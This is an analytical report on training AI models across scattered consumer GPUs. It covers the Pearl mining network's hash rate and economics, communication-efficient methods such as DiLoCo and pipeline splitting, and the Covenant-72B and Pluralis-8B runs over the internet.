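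Basu's single-author preprint from June 2026, which had not yet passed peer review, reports that Pearl's hash rate was 24 exahashes per second (EH/s) at the end of May. Basu converts this into about 320,000 RTX 3090s drawing 112 megawatts, assuming 75 TH/s and 350 watts per card. The power figure excludes cooling and the rest of each computer. If those cards could all train, their combined peak rate would equal that of about 23,000 H100s.

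Basu looked up 8,012 workers in AlphaPool, which supplied about 21% of Pearl's hash rate, to find out what kinds of cards were involved. A worker is a machine or card that reports to a pool.

| Likely type of card | Hash rate (TH/s) | Workers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 to 3070 | 20–75 | 2,029 | 25.3% |
| RTX 3090, or A100 | 75–120 | 2,837 | 35.4% |
| RTX 4080 or 5070 Ti | 120–180 | 1,379 | 17.2% |
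| RTX 4090 or 5080 | 180–300 | 947 | 11.8% |
| RTX 5090 | 300–500 | 486 | 6.1% |
| H100 and newer data-centre chips | over 500 | 289 | 3.6% |
| Older chips and mining-only cards | under 20 | 32 | 0.4% |

About 96% of the workers are in the gaming-card classes. Many are in the RTX 30 series classes, which Ethereum miners bought in huge numbers, so Pearl may have brought some of the old mining fleet back into use, though Basu's data do not show who owned the cards.

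The total of 320,000 is an amount of computing power expressed as RTX 3090s, although Uko (2026), in *AI cryptomining network's 320,000 RTX 3090-class GPUs allegedly burn 112 megawatts*, presents it as a number of cards. The midpoints of the bands in the table give an average of about 150 TH/s per worker, twice the rate that Basu assumes per card. If every worker were one card and the whole network had the same mix of workers, Pearl would have had only about 160,000 cards.

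That assumption may be wrong as well. Basu inferred each card type from its hash rate alone, so an overheating RTX 4090 looks like a slower model, and the data-centre A100 is in the same band as the RTX 3090. Some Ethereum miners reported several machines under one name, and if Pearl miners do the same, a supposed H100 could be a rig full of gaming cards. The sample also covers only the 15 biggest miners in one pool, so it probably misses hobbyists with a single card. By the same rough arithmetic, it represents about 5% of Pearl's hash rate.

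### What the miners earned, and what they displaced

Basu calculates that miners received $1.63 million worth of coins a day, at $0.76 each. Renting 320,000 cards at 20 cents an hour would have cost $1.54 million a day, so revenue was about 1.06 times cost. By this measure, so many miners had joined that little profit was left.

Owners did much better than renters. The same revenue comes to about $5 a day per RTX 3090, while running the card at 350 watts around the clock costs 84 cents a day at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. That revenue is more than three times Ethereum's average payment per card, though the RTX 3090 is better than the average card in Ethereum's fleet. Revenue didn't stay that high everywhere. Tom's Hardware reports that an RTX 5090's revenue fell from about $34 a day to $17.

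The income estimates are uncertain. The price of Pearl's coin rose from $0.30 to $1.70 and fell back to $0.61 within ten days in May. Some passages in Basu's paper use an older price of $0.21, at which mining on a rented RTX 3090 loses 72% of the rental cost, while the main calculation puts the loss at 1%. In Basu's own test, $5.70 worth of RTX 3090 rental earned 1.25 coins, roughly a fifth of what the paper's table predicts for that much rental time. Pools often credit new members slowly, which may explain part of the shortfall.

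The effect on the rental market is better documented. On Vast.ai, the share of cheaper cards in use rose from 57% to 94%. The price of an RTX 3090 had been steady at about 15 cents an hour for six months, then nearly doubled in the two weeks after alpha-miner came out. To separate Pearl's effect from the general demand for AI, Basu compared the 38% price rise for cheaper cards with a 15% rise for data-centre chips, and attributed the 23-percentage-point difference to Pearl. The comparison is reasonable but imperfect, because people also mined Pearl on H100s, which are data-centre chips.

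Some of the displaced work was real AI work. Basu describes a miner who moved five RTX 5090s from an AI rental service to Pearl and reported earning $220 a day. Owners who join for money will leave when they can earn more elsewhere, as Ethereum's did, so a training run that needs the same cards for 100 days would have to pay more than every new coin that appears during that time.

Payment worked very well compared with volunteering. Within about three months of its launch, Pearl gathered a fleet of roughly the same order as Folding@home's 280,000 GPUs. Folding@home's surge was just as quick, so Pearl does not show that money is always faster. But that surge came during a pandemic, and no other appeal for volunteers has succeeded on that scale in two decades. A rising coin price can draw in GPUs at any time, and Ethereum attracted about fifty times as many as Folding@home.

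### Why the work was useless

Pearl's network produced no useful AI computation, according to Basu. This is possible because miners choose the matrices they multiply. To attempt a block, a miner picks two matrices of whole numbers between −64 and 64 and publishes a digital fingerprint of them, so that they can't be swapped later. The software adds noise derived from the fingerprint, multiplies the matrices and turns pieces of the result into hashes. If one of the hashes is low enough, the miner wins the block. Other computers then repeat a small part of the multiplication to check it.

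None of these steps checks whether the numbers came from a language model or the miner made them up. Pearl's designers acknowledge this in their technical paper, and their example program fills the matrices with random numbers. Every piece has the same chance of winning regardless of its contents, so real AI work earns no extra coins. Basu estimates that running a model alongside would slow mining by 10 to 30%, which gives miners a good reason not to run one.

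Basu tested this by writing a miner that uses only random numbers. Pearl's checking software accepted all 20 of its trial proofs, and AlphaPool later accepted 44 results from it on an Nvidia and an AMD card. These results show that random matrices pass. The evidence that nobody on the network does anything useful is weaker, because it comes mainly from one program, alpha-miner. Basu searched the program for text associated with AI software and found none, but programmers can remove or hide such text. The program's memory use supports the finding, because it took up 2.7 to 3.7 GB on the card, too little for the kind of model that Pearl's matrix sizes would suggest, though a very small model could fit.

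Together AI sells cheaper access to a language model under the Pearl name. Basu points out that Together AI runs the model on its own GPUs, not the miners', and uses income from the coin to lower the price.

Stricter checks are possible, but each has a drawback. The numbers in a real model cluster around zero, unlike evenly spread random ones, so a statistical test could tell them apart. Basu shows that a miner could defeat a simple version of this test, at almost no expense, by drawing random numbers from a bell curve. Pearl could instead require matrices from paying customers, which it describes as a future plan, but it would then need customers, as Salad does. Hardware that certifies where data came from would add expense and require trust in the manufacturer.

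A training pool with a coordinator has an advantage because the coordinator hands out the text and the current model, so it can pay only for the calculation it assigned. To check that the machines did that calculation, it still has to repeat some of the work, as BOINC did, or find another way to judge the updates.

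## What home connections, small memories and unreliable machines cost

A pool turns much less of its graphics cards' speed into useful training than a data centre would, whoever supplies the cards. Slow home connections are the best-known reason, but developers have found ways around most of that problem. The cards' small memories and the large number of machines are harder to overcome.

### What a home connection can carry

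In ordinary training, the nodes average their gradients after every batch. The time this takes is

Exchange time = 2 × parameters × bits per number ÷ connection speed

The factor of 2 accounts for each number travelling once in each direction. Epoch AI uses this calculation to find the largest model that home computers could train if each exchange can take up to ten minutes. At 60 megabits per second, a connection carries 36 billion bits in that time, or 18 billion in each direction. At 32 bits per number, that allows about 560 million parameters, which Epoch AI rounds to 600 million. INTELLECT-1 is about 17 times that size. Even for such a small model, ten-minute exchanges would limit training to 14,400 batches in 100 days.

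The same formula gives the eight-day exchange for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or 8.3 days

These figures are a little pessimistic, because home connections usually download faster than they upload. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives average American speeds of 310 megabits per second down and 57 up. If a central server did the averaging and sent the results back at the faster speed, the exchange would take about five days instead of eight. But a server collecting gradients from 10,000 nodes at once would need a connection of 600 gigabits per second. The nodes can also do the averaging among themselves, and *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) uses almost the same factor of 2 for this.

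### How low-communication training cuts the traffic

DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, makes the exchanges much less frequent. All nodes start a round with the same model, and each trains its own copy on its own text for a fixed number of steps. Each node then sends the coordinator an update, which lists how much each parameter changed during the round. The coordinator averages the updates and applies the average to the shared model, adding some momentum so that the model keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier rounds. Every node then downloads the new model and starts again.

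Sending one update per round instead of a gradient after every step cuts traffic by a factor of 500 when a round has 500 steps. According to Epoch AI, DiLoCo's inventors found only a small loss of quality with rounds that long. Charles and colleagues tested rounds of up to 300 steps and found that longer rounds gave slightly worse models, but the difference was smaller for larger models.

Nodes can also use fewer bits for each number. Going from 32 bits to 8 makes an update four times smaller, and going to 4 bits makes it eight times smaller. (Epoch AI's figure of two to four times is correct only when starting from 16 bits.) But too few bits make the model worse. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google on a model with 2 billion parameters. Compared with 16 bits, 4 bits raised the loss, a score for how badly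 a model predicts text, by 0.09%, but 2 bits raised it by 32% and a single bit by 83%.

Nodes can also shrink an update by sending only the largest changes. A node might send the largest quarter and add the rest to its next update, so a small change that recurs in every round builds up until it is large enough to send. Carrying over the unsent changes in this way is called error feedback, and it also makes up for much of the rounding error when nodes use few bits.

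Sending a quarter of the numbers, at 4 bits each, only halves the traffic, because the message must also include their positions. A simple map of those positions takes one bit per parameter, which makes it as big as the numbers sent. Sending a much smaller share saves far more. Rahman reports that one training run over the internet compressed its updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality.

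Finally, nodes can keep computing during the exchange. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them one after another while training continues. The total traffic stays the same, but most of the waiting disappears. INTELLECT-1's nodes spent 7 of every 45 minutes exchanging updates, so perfect overlap would have let them do 18% more work in the same time. But overlap also makes nodes train for a few steps with slightly outdated parameters. Douillard and colleagues exchanged one of 24 fragments at every step and allowed two steps for the result to come back.

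The table shows the effect of these savings for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 at 60 megabits per second, assuming that the 146-fold compression is relative to 32-bit updates.

| Method | One exchange | Exchanges | Total exchange time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, 32 bits | 8.3 days | 235,000 | over 5,000 years |
| 500 steps per round, 32 bits | 8.3 days | 470 | 11 years |
| 500 steps per round, 4 bits | 25 hours | 470 | 16 months |
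| The same, largest quarter only, with map | 12 hours | 470 | 8 months |
| 500 steps per round, 146-fold compression | 1.4 hours | 470 | 27 days |

With overlap, the nodes could also train during those 27 days, so in theory bandwidth doesn't rule out even a model of this size. But developers have not tested many of these techniques together at scale, and several small losses of quality could add up to a large one.

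Slow machines also need less bandwidth than fast ones. Charles and colleagues simulated a 10-billion-parameter model and found that ordinary training needs 105 gigabits per second to keep the chips busy half the time. With 300 steps per round, 0.5 gigabits per second is enough. That is still eight times the home upload speed, but the simulated nodes finish a step in 0.8 seconds. A node that takes ten times as long per step needs a tenth of the bandwidth.

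### The distribution penalty

Rare exchanges also let the copies of the model drift apart. A faster connection wouldn't prevent this, and more copies make it worse.

Charles and colleagues measured the effect by training models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight copies. They used 30 steps per round and mostly 20 tokens per parameter. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for the smallest model and 1.1% higher for the largest. Loss falls so slowly as compute grows that making up for a loss that is 1% too high takes over 20% more compute.

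They summarised the results for different model sizes and numbers of copies in one formula:

Loss = 19.226 × parameters^−0.0985 × copies^0.0116

A developer who uses more copies can get back to the same loss by training a larger model. To cancel the last term, the model has to grow by a factor of copies^(0.0116 ÷ 0.0985), which is copies^0.118. At 20 tokens per parameter, training compute grows with the square of model size, so the exponent doubles:

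Distribution penalty = copies^0.236

This gives a penalty of 1.6 for eight copies and about 9 for 10,000. Epoch AI used the same experiments and put the penalty for eight copies at 1.5. Applying that factor for each eightfold increase gives a penalty of about 6 for 10,000 copies (1.5^4.43, since 10,000 is 8^4.43). The small difference at eight copies therefore grows to almost 50% at 10,000.

Ten thousand copies is 1,250 times the largest number in these experiments, so both figures are extrapolations. The formula is also doubtful. Charles and colleagues compared four formulas by how well they predicted results not used to fit them, and this one did worst, with an average error of 0.44% against 0.25% for the best. They leave the correct form as an open problem.

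Some evidence suggests that the penalty is smaller for large models. Converting the measured differences into compute with the formula for ordinary training gives a penalty of 2.2 for eight copies at 35 million parameters, but only 1.25 at 2.4 billion. If the penalty stayed at 1.25 for each eightfold increase in copies, it would be 2.7 for 10,000 copies. But the penalty may not keep shrinking as models grow, because with four copies the loss was just under 0.3% too high at both 2.4 billion and 10 billion parameters.

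| Basis of the extrapolation | 8 copies | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula from Charles and colleagues | 1.6 | 3.0 | 5.1 | 8.8 |
| Epoch AI's factor of 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Difference measured at 2.4 billion parameters | 1.25 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 |

Newer results are more encouraging for small numbers of copies. Douillard and colleagues found that their method, Decoupled DiLoCo, matched ordinary training with eight copies of the model at sizes of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. It did slightly worse with 16 copies, but they expect larger models and more text to reduce the difference.

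Part of the improvement comes from a better way of combining updates. Updates from different copies point in almost perpendicular directions, so a plain average gets shorter as the number of copies grows. With 16 copies it is a quarter as long as a single update, and with 10,000 it would be a hundredth as long. Douillard and colleagues average the lengths and directions separately for most of the model. With 16 copies, this raised the average score on image tests from 28.2 to 33.6. All these experiments ran on Google's data-centre chips, and 16 copies is far fewer than thousands of home computers.

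Batch size is also a problem for large pools, because Charles and colleagues found that the best total batch grows only with about the cube root of the number of copies. Going from 8 copies to 10,000 would therefore cut each node's best share by a factor of about 110. That share may be too little text for a graphics card to process efficiently, and larger shares would make the model somewhat worse.

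### What fits on one card

So far, every node has held a complete copy of the model. Training takes much more memory than storing the model, usually about 16 bytes per parameter. The parameter and its gradient take 2 bytes each, a more precise copy of the parameter takes 4, and two running averages that the optimiser uses to set the size of each change take 8. The card must also hold activations, the intermediate results of each layer, until it has calculated the gradients.

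The table shows the largest model that fits if a quarter of the memory is set aside for activations and other needs.

| Method | Bytes per parameter on the card | 8 GB | 16 GB | 24 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16 | 0.4 billion | 0.75 billion | 1.1 billion |
| 8-bit running averages, no precise copy | 6 | 1 billion | 2 billion | 3 billion |
| Only parameters and gradients on the card | 4 | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 4.5 billion |

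Both ways of saving memory have drawbacks. Less precise numbers can make training less stable. If the card keeps only parameters and gradients, everything else has to move to the computer's main memory, and the card may have to wait while data travel back and forth. A model with 4.5 billion parameters would need 54 GB of main memory for this, which most gaming computers don't have. A card can also recalculate activations when it needs them instead of storing them all, but this raises the work from 6 to about 8 FLOP per parameter per token, so about a quarter of the card's work is repeated calculation.

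Each card's memory limits the size of the model, however many cards join. The example pool of 1,000 cards had 9e22 FLOP, which is best used to train a model with 27 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. If the cards have 24 GB each and use the 6-byte method, each can hold a model of only 3 billion parameters. To use all the compute, the pool would have to train that model on 5 trillion tokens, or about 1,700 per parameter instead of 20.

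Such a model is overtrained. It is very good for its size and takes little compute to run, but a larger one would have been better. Rahman estimates that training on 7 times the best number of tokens per parameter wastes about 37% of the compute, and that training on 51 times the best number wastes almost 80%. The small pool would use more than 80 times the best number. A pool with ten times as many cards would need 50 trillion tokens for the same model, and it would be hard to find that much good text without repeating some.

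### Splitting a model across nodes

Pipeline parallelism gets around the memory limit by giving each node only some of the model's layers. The first node runs a batch of text through its layers and sends the activations to the next node, which does the same. The last node compares the model's predictions with the real text, and the nodes pass corrections back in reverse order.

Long (2024) points out in *Decentralized Training Looms*, an essay for the start-up Pluralis, that one layer of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes about 2 GB at 16 bits. That is enough memory to run the layer, but training it takes about 14 GB before activations. This would fit on a 24 GB card and barely on a 16 GB card, while an 8 GB card would need the memory-saving methods above. The model has 80 layers, so a chain with one layer per card would need 80 cards for each copy of the model.

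The nodes also have to send data for every token instead of once per round. Each layer of this model passes on 8,192 numbers per token, or 16 kilobytes at 16 bits each. A node in the middle of the chain sends 16 kilobytes forwards and another 16 kilobytes of corrections backwards. At 60 megabits per second, the node can handle about 230 tokens a second. An RTX 3090 at 30% utilisation could process about 4,000 tokens a second for one layer, so it would be idle 94% of the time.

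Larger models make better use of the connection. Doubling the width of the layers doubles the activations the graphics cards send but quadruples the computation, so the cards spend more time computing for each byte sent. SWARM, a method from 2023, relies on this effect. It also gives the same layers to several nodes, and each node sends its output to any available node that holds the next layers, so training continues when someone leaves. According to Long, SWARM trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters at 200 megabits per second in about twice the normal time.

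Protocol Models, a later method from Pluralis, restricts the activations to a small set of patterns, which makes them up to 100 times smaller. In the Llama example, the connection could then carry about 23,000 tokens a second, far more than the card can process. According to Epoch AI, Pluralis has used the method to train a model with 8 billion parameters. Other researchers split mixture-of-experts models by placing different experts on different nodes.

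Compression may also reduce the model's quality, and the loss can build up with each link. Using cautious assumptions, Rahman estimates that splitting a model into eight parts leaves 56% of the compute's value, a loss of about 8% per link. At that rate, a chain of 80 nodes would keep almost none of the value. Long chains therefore make sense only if the compression is almost lossless, as Pluralis hopes, and short chains are safer.

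Splitting the model also reduces the number of copies that drift apart. If 10,000 nodes form chains of eight, there are only 1,250 copies, and Epoch AI's factor gives a distribution penalty of 4 instead of 6. Each node also exchanges updates only for its own layers. Eight cards with 24 GB each could hold about 9 billion parameters in ordinary training, or 24 billion with the 6-byte method.

*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a way to avoid sending activations during training. Their start-up, Spheroid Labs, divides a model into blocks and gives each block its own task of recovering the right text from a version with a certain amount of noise. Nodes can train their blocks separately, and the blocks work together only when the finished model runs. On a small text model, the method reached a loss of 1.36, compared with about 1.32 for ordinary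 training. The result is promising, but it comes from the company's own short paper and is only weak evidence that the method would work for models with billions of parameters.

### Why generating samples is easier

Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from scored answers, is better suited to scattered graphics cards because much of the work is generating the answers, which each node can do alone.

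Generating answers also takes much less memory than training, because it needs no gradients or running averages. With a quarter of its memory set aside for other uses, a 24 GB card could hold about 9 billion parameters at 16 bits or 36 billion at 4 bits. Speed is also less of a problem, because producing text one token at a time depends mainly on how fast the card can read its memory. An RTX 4090 does 16-bit calculations at a sixth of an H100's speed but reads its memory almost a third as fast.

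Nearly all the traffic is downloads, which are faster than uploads on most home connections. Downloading a 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes about 7 minutes at the average American speed, while a 10,000-token answer is only about 40 kilobytes of text to upload. Nodes can keep generating answers while a new version downloads, because developers can often use answers from a model two to five steps out of date. If a computer drops out, the pool loses only an unfinished answer.

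In reinforcement learning, updating the model's parameters still takes machines with plenty of memory and good connections. For INTELLECT-2, which Prime Intellect trained over the internet, the machines that generated answers used four times as much compute as those that updated the parameters, so up to four fifths of the work could be spread across scattered computers. The method also needs a capable model to start from.

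### Departures, slow machines and cheating

A home computer that leaves in the middle of a round loses half a round of work on average, or 19 minutes if rounds last 38 minutes. When it returns, downloading a 3-billion-parameter model takes about 3 more minutes. Together, the lost work and the download take up 18% of a two-hour session, 7% of a five-hour session and 2% of a full day.

The rest of the pool doesn't have to stop when someone leaves. Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year. Ordinary training that could adapt to failures spent 58% of the available chip time on useful work. Dividing the chips into eight independent groups raised that to 88%, though home computers leave far more often than once a year. In another test, they increased the number of model copies from 4 to as many as 16 for part of the run, imitating machines that are free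 only at certain times of day. This shortened training by up to 38% without making the model worse.

Waiting for slow machines can waste a lot of time. Douillard and colleagues combined two generations of Google chips and added random differences in speed. Before those were added, the slowest nodes were 18% behind the fastest. When every node waited for all the others, only 84% of the chip time was useful. When the system waited only briefly for late updates, it lost almost no time and quality was about the same.

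Home cards differ much more, since an RTX 4090 is nearly seven times as fast as an RTX 3060. A coordinator would have to set a deadline for each round and give more weight to updates from nodes that had processed more text. In simulations by Toth and Oprisa, a model trained just as well when 86% of updates arrived on time as when all of them did, but quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% did.

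Judging by BOINC's experience, checking strangers' work could use from a few percent of the pool's compute, with spot checks, to half of it, with full duplication. Training is harder to check because different types of graphics card round numbers differently, so results from two honest volunteers may not match exactly.

### The deductions together

The table assumes 10,000 home cards in chains of eight, which makes 1,250 copies of the model. "Low" means a low estimate of useful training. The first row starts from a data centre's 40% and allows for recalculating activations. The losses from long rounds and compressed updates, and the low value for compressed activations, come from Rahman's estimates. Several other values, especially for late updates and checking, are judgements based on the evidence above.

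| Deduction | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of peak speed while computing | 20% | 30% | 35% |
| Time left after waiting for exchanges | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| Work left after departures | 82% | 93% | 98% |
| Work that arrives on time | 75% | 90% | 98% |
| Work left after checking | 50% | 90% | 97% |
| Utilisation (product of the rows above) | 5% | 20% | 32% |
| Value left after long rounds and compressed updates | 89% | 94% | 97% |
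| Value left after compressing activations | 56% | 80% | 100% |
| Penalty for 1,250 copies | 5.4 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Total distribution penalty | 11 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| Useful share of peak speed | 0.5% | 4% | 14% |

The low column is very unlikely, because everything would have to go badly at once. The table leaves out loss from overtraining, which depends on how much compute the pool has relative to the size of model its chains can hold. In the central case, the pool needs about ten times the peak computing power of a data centre to do the same training.

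## What has been trained over the internet so far, and on whose hardware

Completed training runs can test parts of this estimate, mainly the utilisation. The largest publicly tested model trained over the internet has 72 billion parameters. Every participant in that run needed at least eight B200s, Nvidia data-centre chips more than twice as fast as the H100. The best-documented run with gaming cards produced a model of 8.6 billion parameters using about a fifteenth as much compute, and gaming cards supplied only about an eighth of that run's computing power.

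### The runs compared

The figures in the table come mainly from two technical reports, *Covenant-72B* by Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) and *Agora* by Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), and from Epoch AI for the older runs. A dash marks a figure that none of these sources gives. Each percentage is a model's average score on seven multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, which Lidin and colleagues gave to all the models under the same conditions. Random guessing would score about 32%.

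| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Participants | Hardware | Quality against a central run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6e22 | Up to 14 approved nodes | Up to 112 H100s | 58%; Llama-2-7B, with 40% more compute, 61% |
| Consilience 40B, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9e23 | Approved nodes | – | 49%; K2, with 1.9 times the compute, 69% |
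| Pluralis, 8B, 2025 | 8 billion | – | 6e22 or more | – | – | – |
| Pluralis, 7.5B, 2025 | 7.5 billion | – | – | Volunteers | – | – |
| INTELLECT-2, 2025 | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning only | – | Over 800 nodes | – | – |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8e23 | At least 70 nodes, up to 20 at a time | 8 or more B200s per node | 70%; K2, with 15% more compute, 69% |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1e22 | 176 operators, about 60 nodes at a time, plus 44 company nodes | Gaming, workstation and data-centre cards | Training loss slightly higher than in a central run |

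INTELLECT-1 used only data-centre chips, and Prime Intellect chose the participants. Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*, apparently describing this run, reports that people could contribute only by renting H100s the company had selected, for around $20 an hour (probably the price of an eight-chip machine). Contributors therefore sponsored the run by paying for rented hardware, none of which was idle.

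INTELLECT-1 was somewhat weak for the compute used to train it. Llama-2-7B, a Meta model from 2023, did better on all seven tests. Epoch AI puts INTELLECT-1's general ability level with that of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which was trained with a similar amount of compute at around the same time. That model specialises in programming, so it isn't an ideal comparison.

Nous Research, another start-up, also chose the participants for Consilience 40B. Ordinary training of a model this size takes about 640 GB of graphics memory, so each node almost certainly had several data-centre chips. The model was trained with nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but did worse on every test. It scored 24% on MMLU, a four-choice test of school and university subjects, which is no better than guessing. Lidin and colleagues tested a saved copy from the first run of an ongoing project, so later versions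 may be better.

Epoch AI reports that a volunteer network trained Pluralis's earlier 7.5B model, but not how many of the volunteers had gaming cards. It lists Pluralis's earlier 8B model among three runs that each used between 6e22 and 6e23 FLOP. Training an 8B model with even 6e22 FLOP would take 1.25 trillion tokens, two and a half times as many as Pluralis used in its 2026 run, so the compute range listed for that model needs confirmation.

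INTELLECT-2 had far more nodes than any of the other runs, but their work was easier. Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, a finished model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and most of the nodes only generated answers for reinforcement learning. The run shows that a coordinator can manage hundreds of machines at once, but not that 800 machines could train a model from scratch. Prime Intellect trained its next and larger project, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting, according to Epoch AI.

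### Covenant-72B

The start-up Covenant AI ran the largest of these projects with researchers from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without the company's approval. Each node held a complete copy of the model, spread over its chips, and exchanged updates every 30 steps. An average of 16.9 nodes, each with eight B200s, contributed to each round. Together they had about 135 chips, with roughly the 16-bit computing power of 300 H100s.

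Because strangers could join, Covenant AI needed a way to decide whose work to accept and reward. Nodes uploaded their updates to cloud storage, where a program called a validator tested a sample of them. The validator ran the model on a little text before and after applying an update and measured how much the loss fell. It did this with text it had assigned to that node and with other text. If the update helped more with the other text, the node had probably copied someone else's work, and its score went negative.

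The validator chose up to 20 of the best-scoring nodes for each round. It kept slightly more nodes active than it needed, so that a spare could immediately replace any node that dropped out. The software also scaled the updates before averaging them, so that a single huge update couldn't damage the model.

Participants earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain whose members supply computing power for AI tasks. Like Pearl, Bittensor can pay for hardware without waiting for customers, but these rewards depended on whether the work improved a model. Checking the work also took less computation than BOINC's duplication, because the validator tested only some of the nodes on small amounts of text.

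Most of these participants were probably professionals who already had machines with eight B200s or expected the rewards to cover the rent, not gamers with spare hardware. Eight B200s have the computing power of about 18 H100s, which would cost about $43 an hour to rent at Vast.ai's November price for H100s. That is about $1,000 a day, more than most people would spend on a hobby.

In each round, nodes computed for 20 minutes and exchanged updates for about 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5% of the time computing. In INTELLECT-1, the share was 82%. Lidin and colleagues put its pause for exchanging updates at 8.3 minutes, while Epoch AI puts it at 7.

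The 94.5% is a share of time, and utilisation was much lower. In one round, a node processed 30 batches of 192 texts with 2,048 tokens each, or 11.8 million tokens. Training a model with 72 billion parameters on that many tokens takes 5.1e18 FLOP. Eight B200s at their peak 16-bit rate could do about 2.3e19 FLOP in the same 21 minutes, so utilisation was about 22%.

By the same calculation, 20 nodes did about 8e16 FLOP/s of useful work. Epoch AI credited this network with 9e17 FLOP/s in late 2025, which is probably about ten times too high. That figure is two and a half times the peak 16-bit rate of 160 B200s (eight per node), although some participants had more than eight chips. At an average of 16.9 nodes, training on 1.1 trillion tokens would have taken about 80 days without interruptions.

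The reported connection speeds are also doubtful. Lidin and colleagues report measuring the 70 seconds with downloads limited to 500 megabits per second and uploads to 110. But even after 146-fold compression, an update for this model is about 2 GB, which would take 143 seconds to upload at that speed. Downloading the updates from 19 other nodes would take another ten minutes. The times would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes per second, which is eight times faster. At average American home speeds, the exchange would take about 20 minutes, which is as long as the computing takes.

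The finished model did about as well as two older models trained in ordinary data centres, the LLM360 project's 65-billion-parameter K2 and Meta's Llama-2-70B from 2023.

| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.8e23 | 5.5e23 | 8.4e23 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 80.9% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
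| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.6% | 82.5% | 82.6% |
| OpenBookQA (applying science facts) | 44.0% | 48.0% | 49.4% |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous words) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |

This is a good result for a model trained by strangers, but it doesn't show how much training over the internet reduced the model's quality. Covenant AI used newer and probably better training data than K2's, and finished with 14 billion tokens of higher-quality text that included instructions, code and mathematics. Lidin and colleagues attribute most of the differences to data and training recipes. A model trained centrally on the same data could also have done better than K2, but nobody has trained one at this size.

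The run also had trouble keeping enough participants. When fewer nodes joined than planned, Covenant AI extended the training schedule to reach its target number of tokens. After the pooled run, it separately fine-tuned the model for conversation. The resulting chat model beat K2's chat version on competition mathematics (26% against 19%) but did worse on school-level word problems (64% against 79%).

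### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis's run from 14 May to 23 June 2026 used a pool closer to the kind this estimate is about. The company divided the model's 32 layers into seven groups and gave each node one group. Outsiders could join only the five middle groups. Pluralis supplied all 24 nodes for the first and last groups and four for each middle group, 44 in total.

The company admitted up to about 60 outside nodes at a time. Over the whole run, 176 people or organisations contributed 330 nodes. Only about 105 GPUs were working at once, although Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) refers to "thousands".

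Each outside node needed a graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of main memory and a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second. Fifty-five percent of the outside nodes had RTX 4090s or 5090s. The others had workstation cards or the L40S, a data-centre card.

Many of the gaming cards were probably not in gamers' homes. The median node had 504 GB of main memory, whereas gaming computers usually have 16 to 64 GB. It also had a download speed of 703 megabits per second, more than twice the American home average. These figures seem closer to those of servers on Vast.ai, where some contributors may have rented their machines.

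Gaming cards also fell as a share of the outside nodes connected at one time, from 49% in late May to 40%, or about 24 cards, in late June. At the rates in the earlier table of cards, the 24 to 30 gaming cards provided around 5,000 TFLOP/s, about as much as five H100s.

Avraham and colleagues put the pool's peak rate at 39,749 TFLOP/s, equal to about 40 H100s, so the gaming cards provided about an eighth of it. Pluralis's nodes in the first and last groups averaged 504 TFLOP/s, the rating of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 workstation card. If its other nodes had the same card, the company supplied 56% of the pool's computing power. The gaming cards contributed at most about 4e21 FLOP to the finished model, less than a twentieth of what the example pool of 1,000 cards could do in 100 days.

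The pool processed about 170,000 tokens a second. Per unit of peak computing power, it ran at 63% of the speed Avraham and colleagues give for training a similar model on linked H100s. About 26 H100s in a data centre could have matched the pool, and renting them for 40 days at $2.40 an hour each would have cost about $60,000.

Utilisation was 24% for the pool as a whole and 19 to 22% in the groups that included outside nodes. These figures and Covenant-72B's 22% are close to the central estimate of 20% for a pool of home cards, although both runs had much better connections than most homes. Neither run tests the estimated penalty for thousands of nodes, because no part of either model had more than about 20 copies.

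### What happened when nodes came and went

The Pluralis-8B training run tolerated unreliable participants well. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, but throughput stayed nearly constant apart from two short drops. When many nodes left together around step 40,000, the loss rose briefly and recovered within a few thousand steps. In tests with a smaller model, though, training slowed noticeably when fewer than about 85% of nodes completed an exchange, a stricter limit than the 60% in Toth and Oprisa's simulations.

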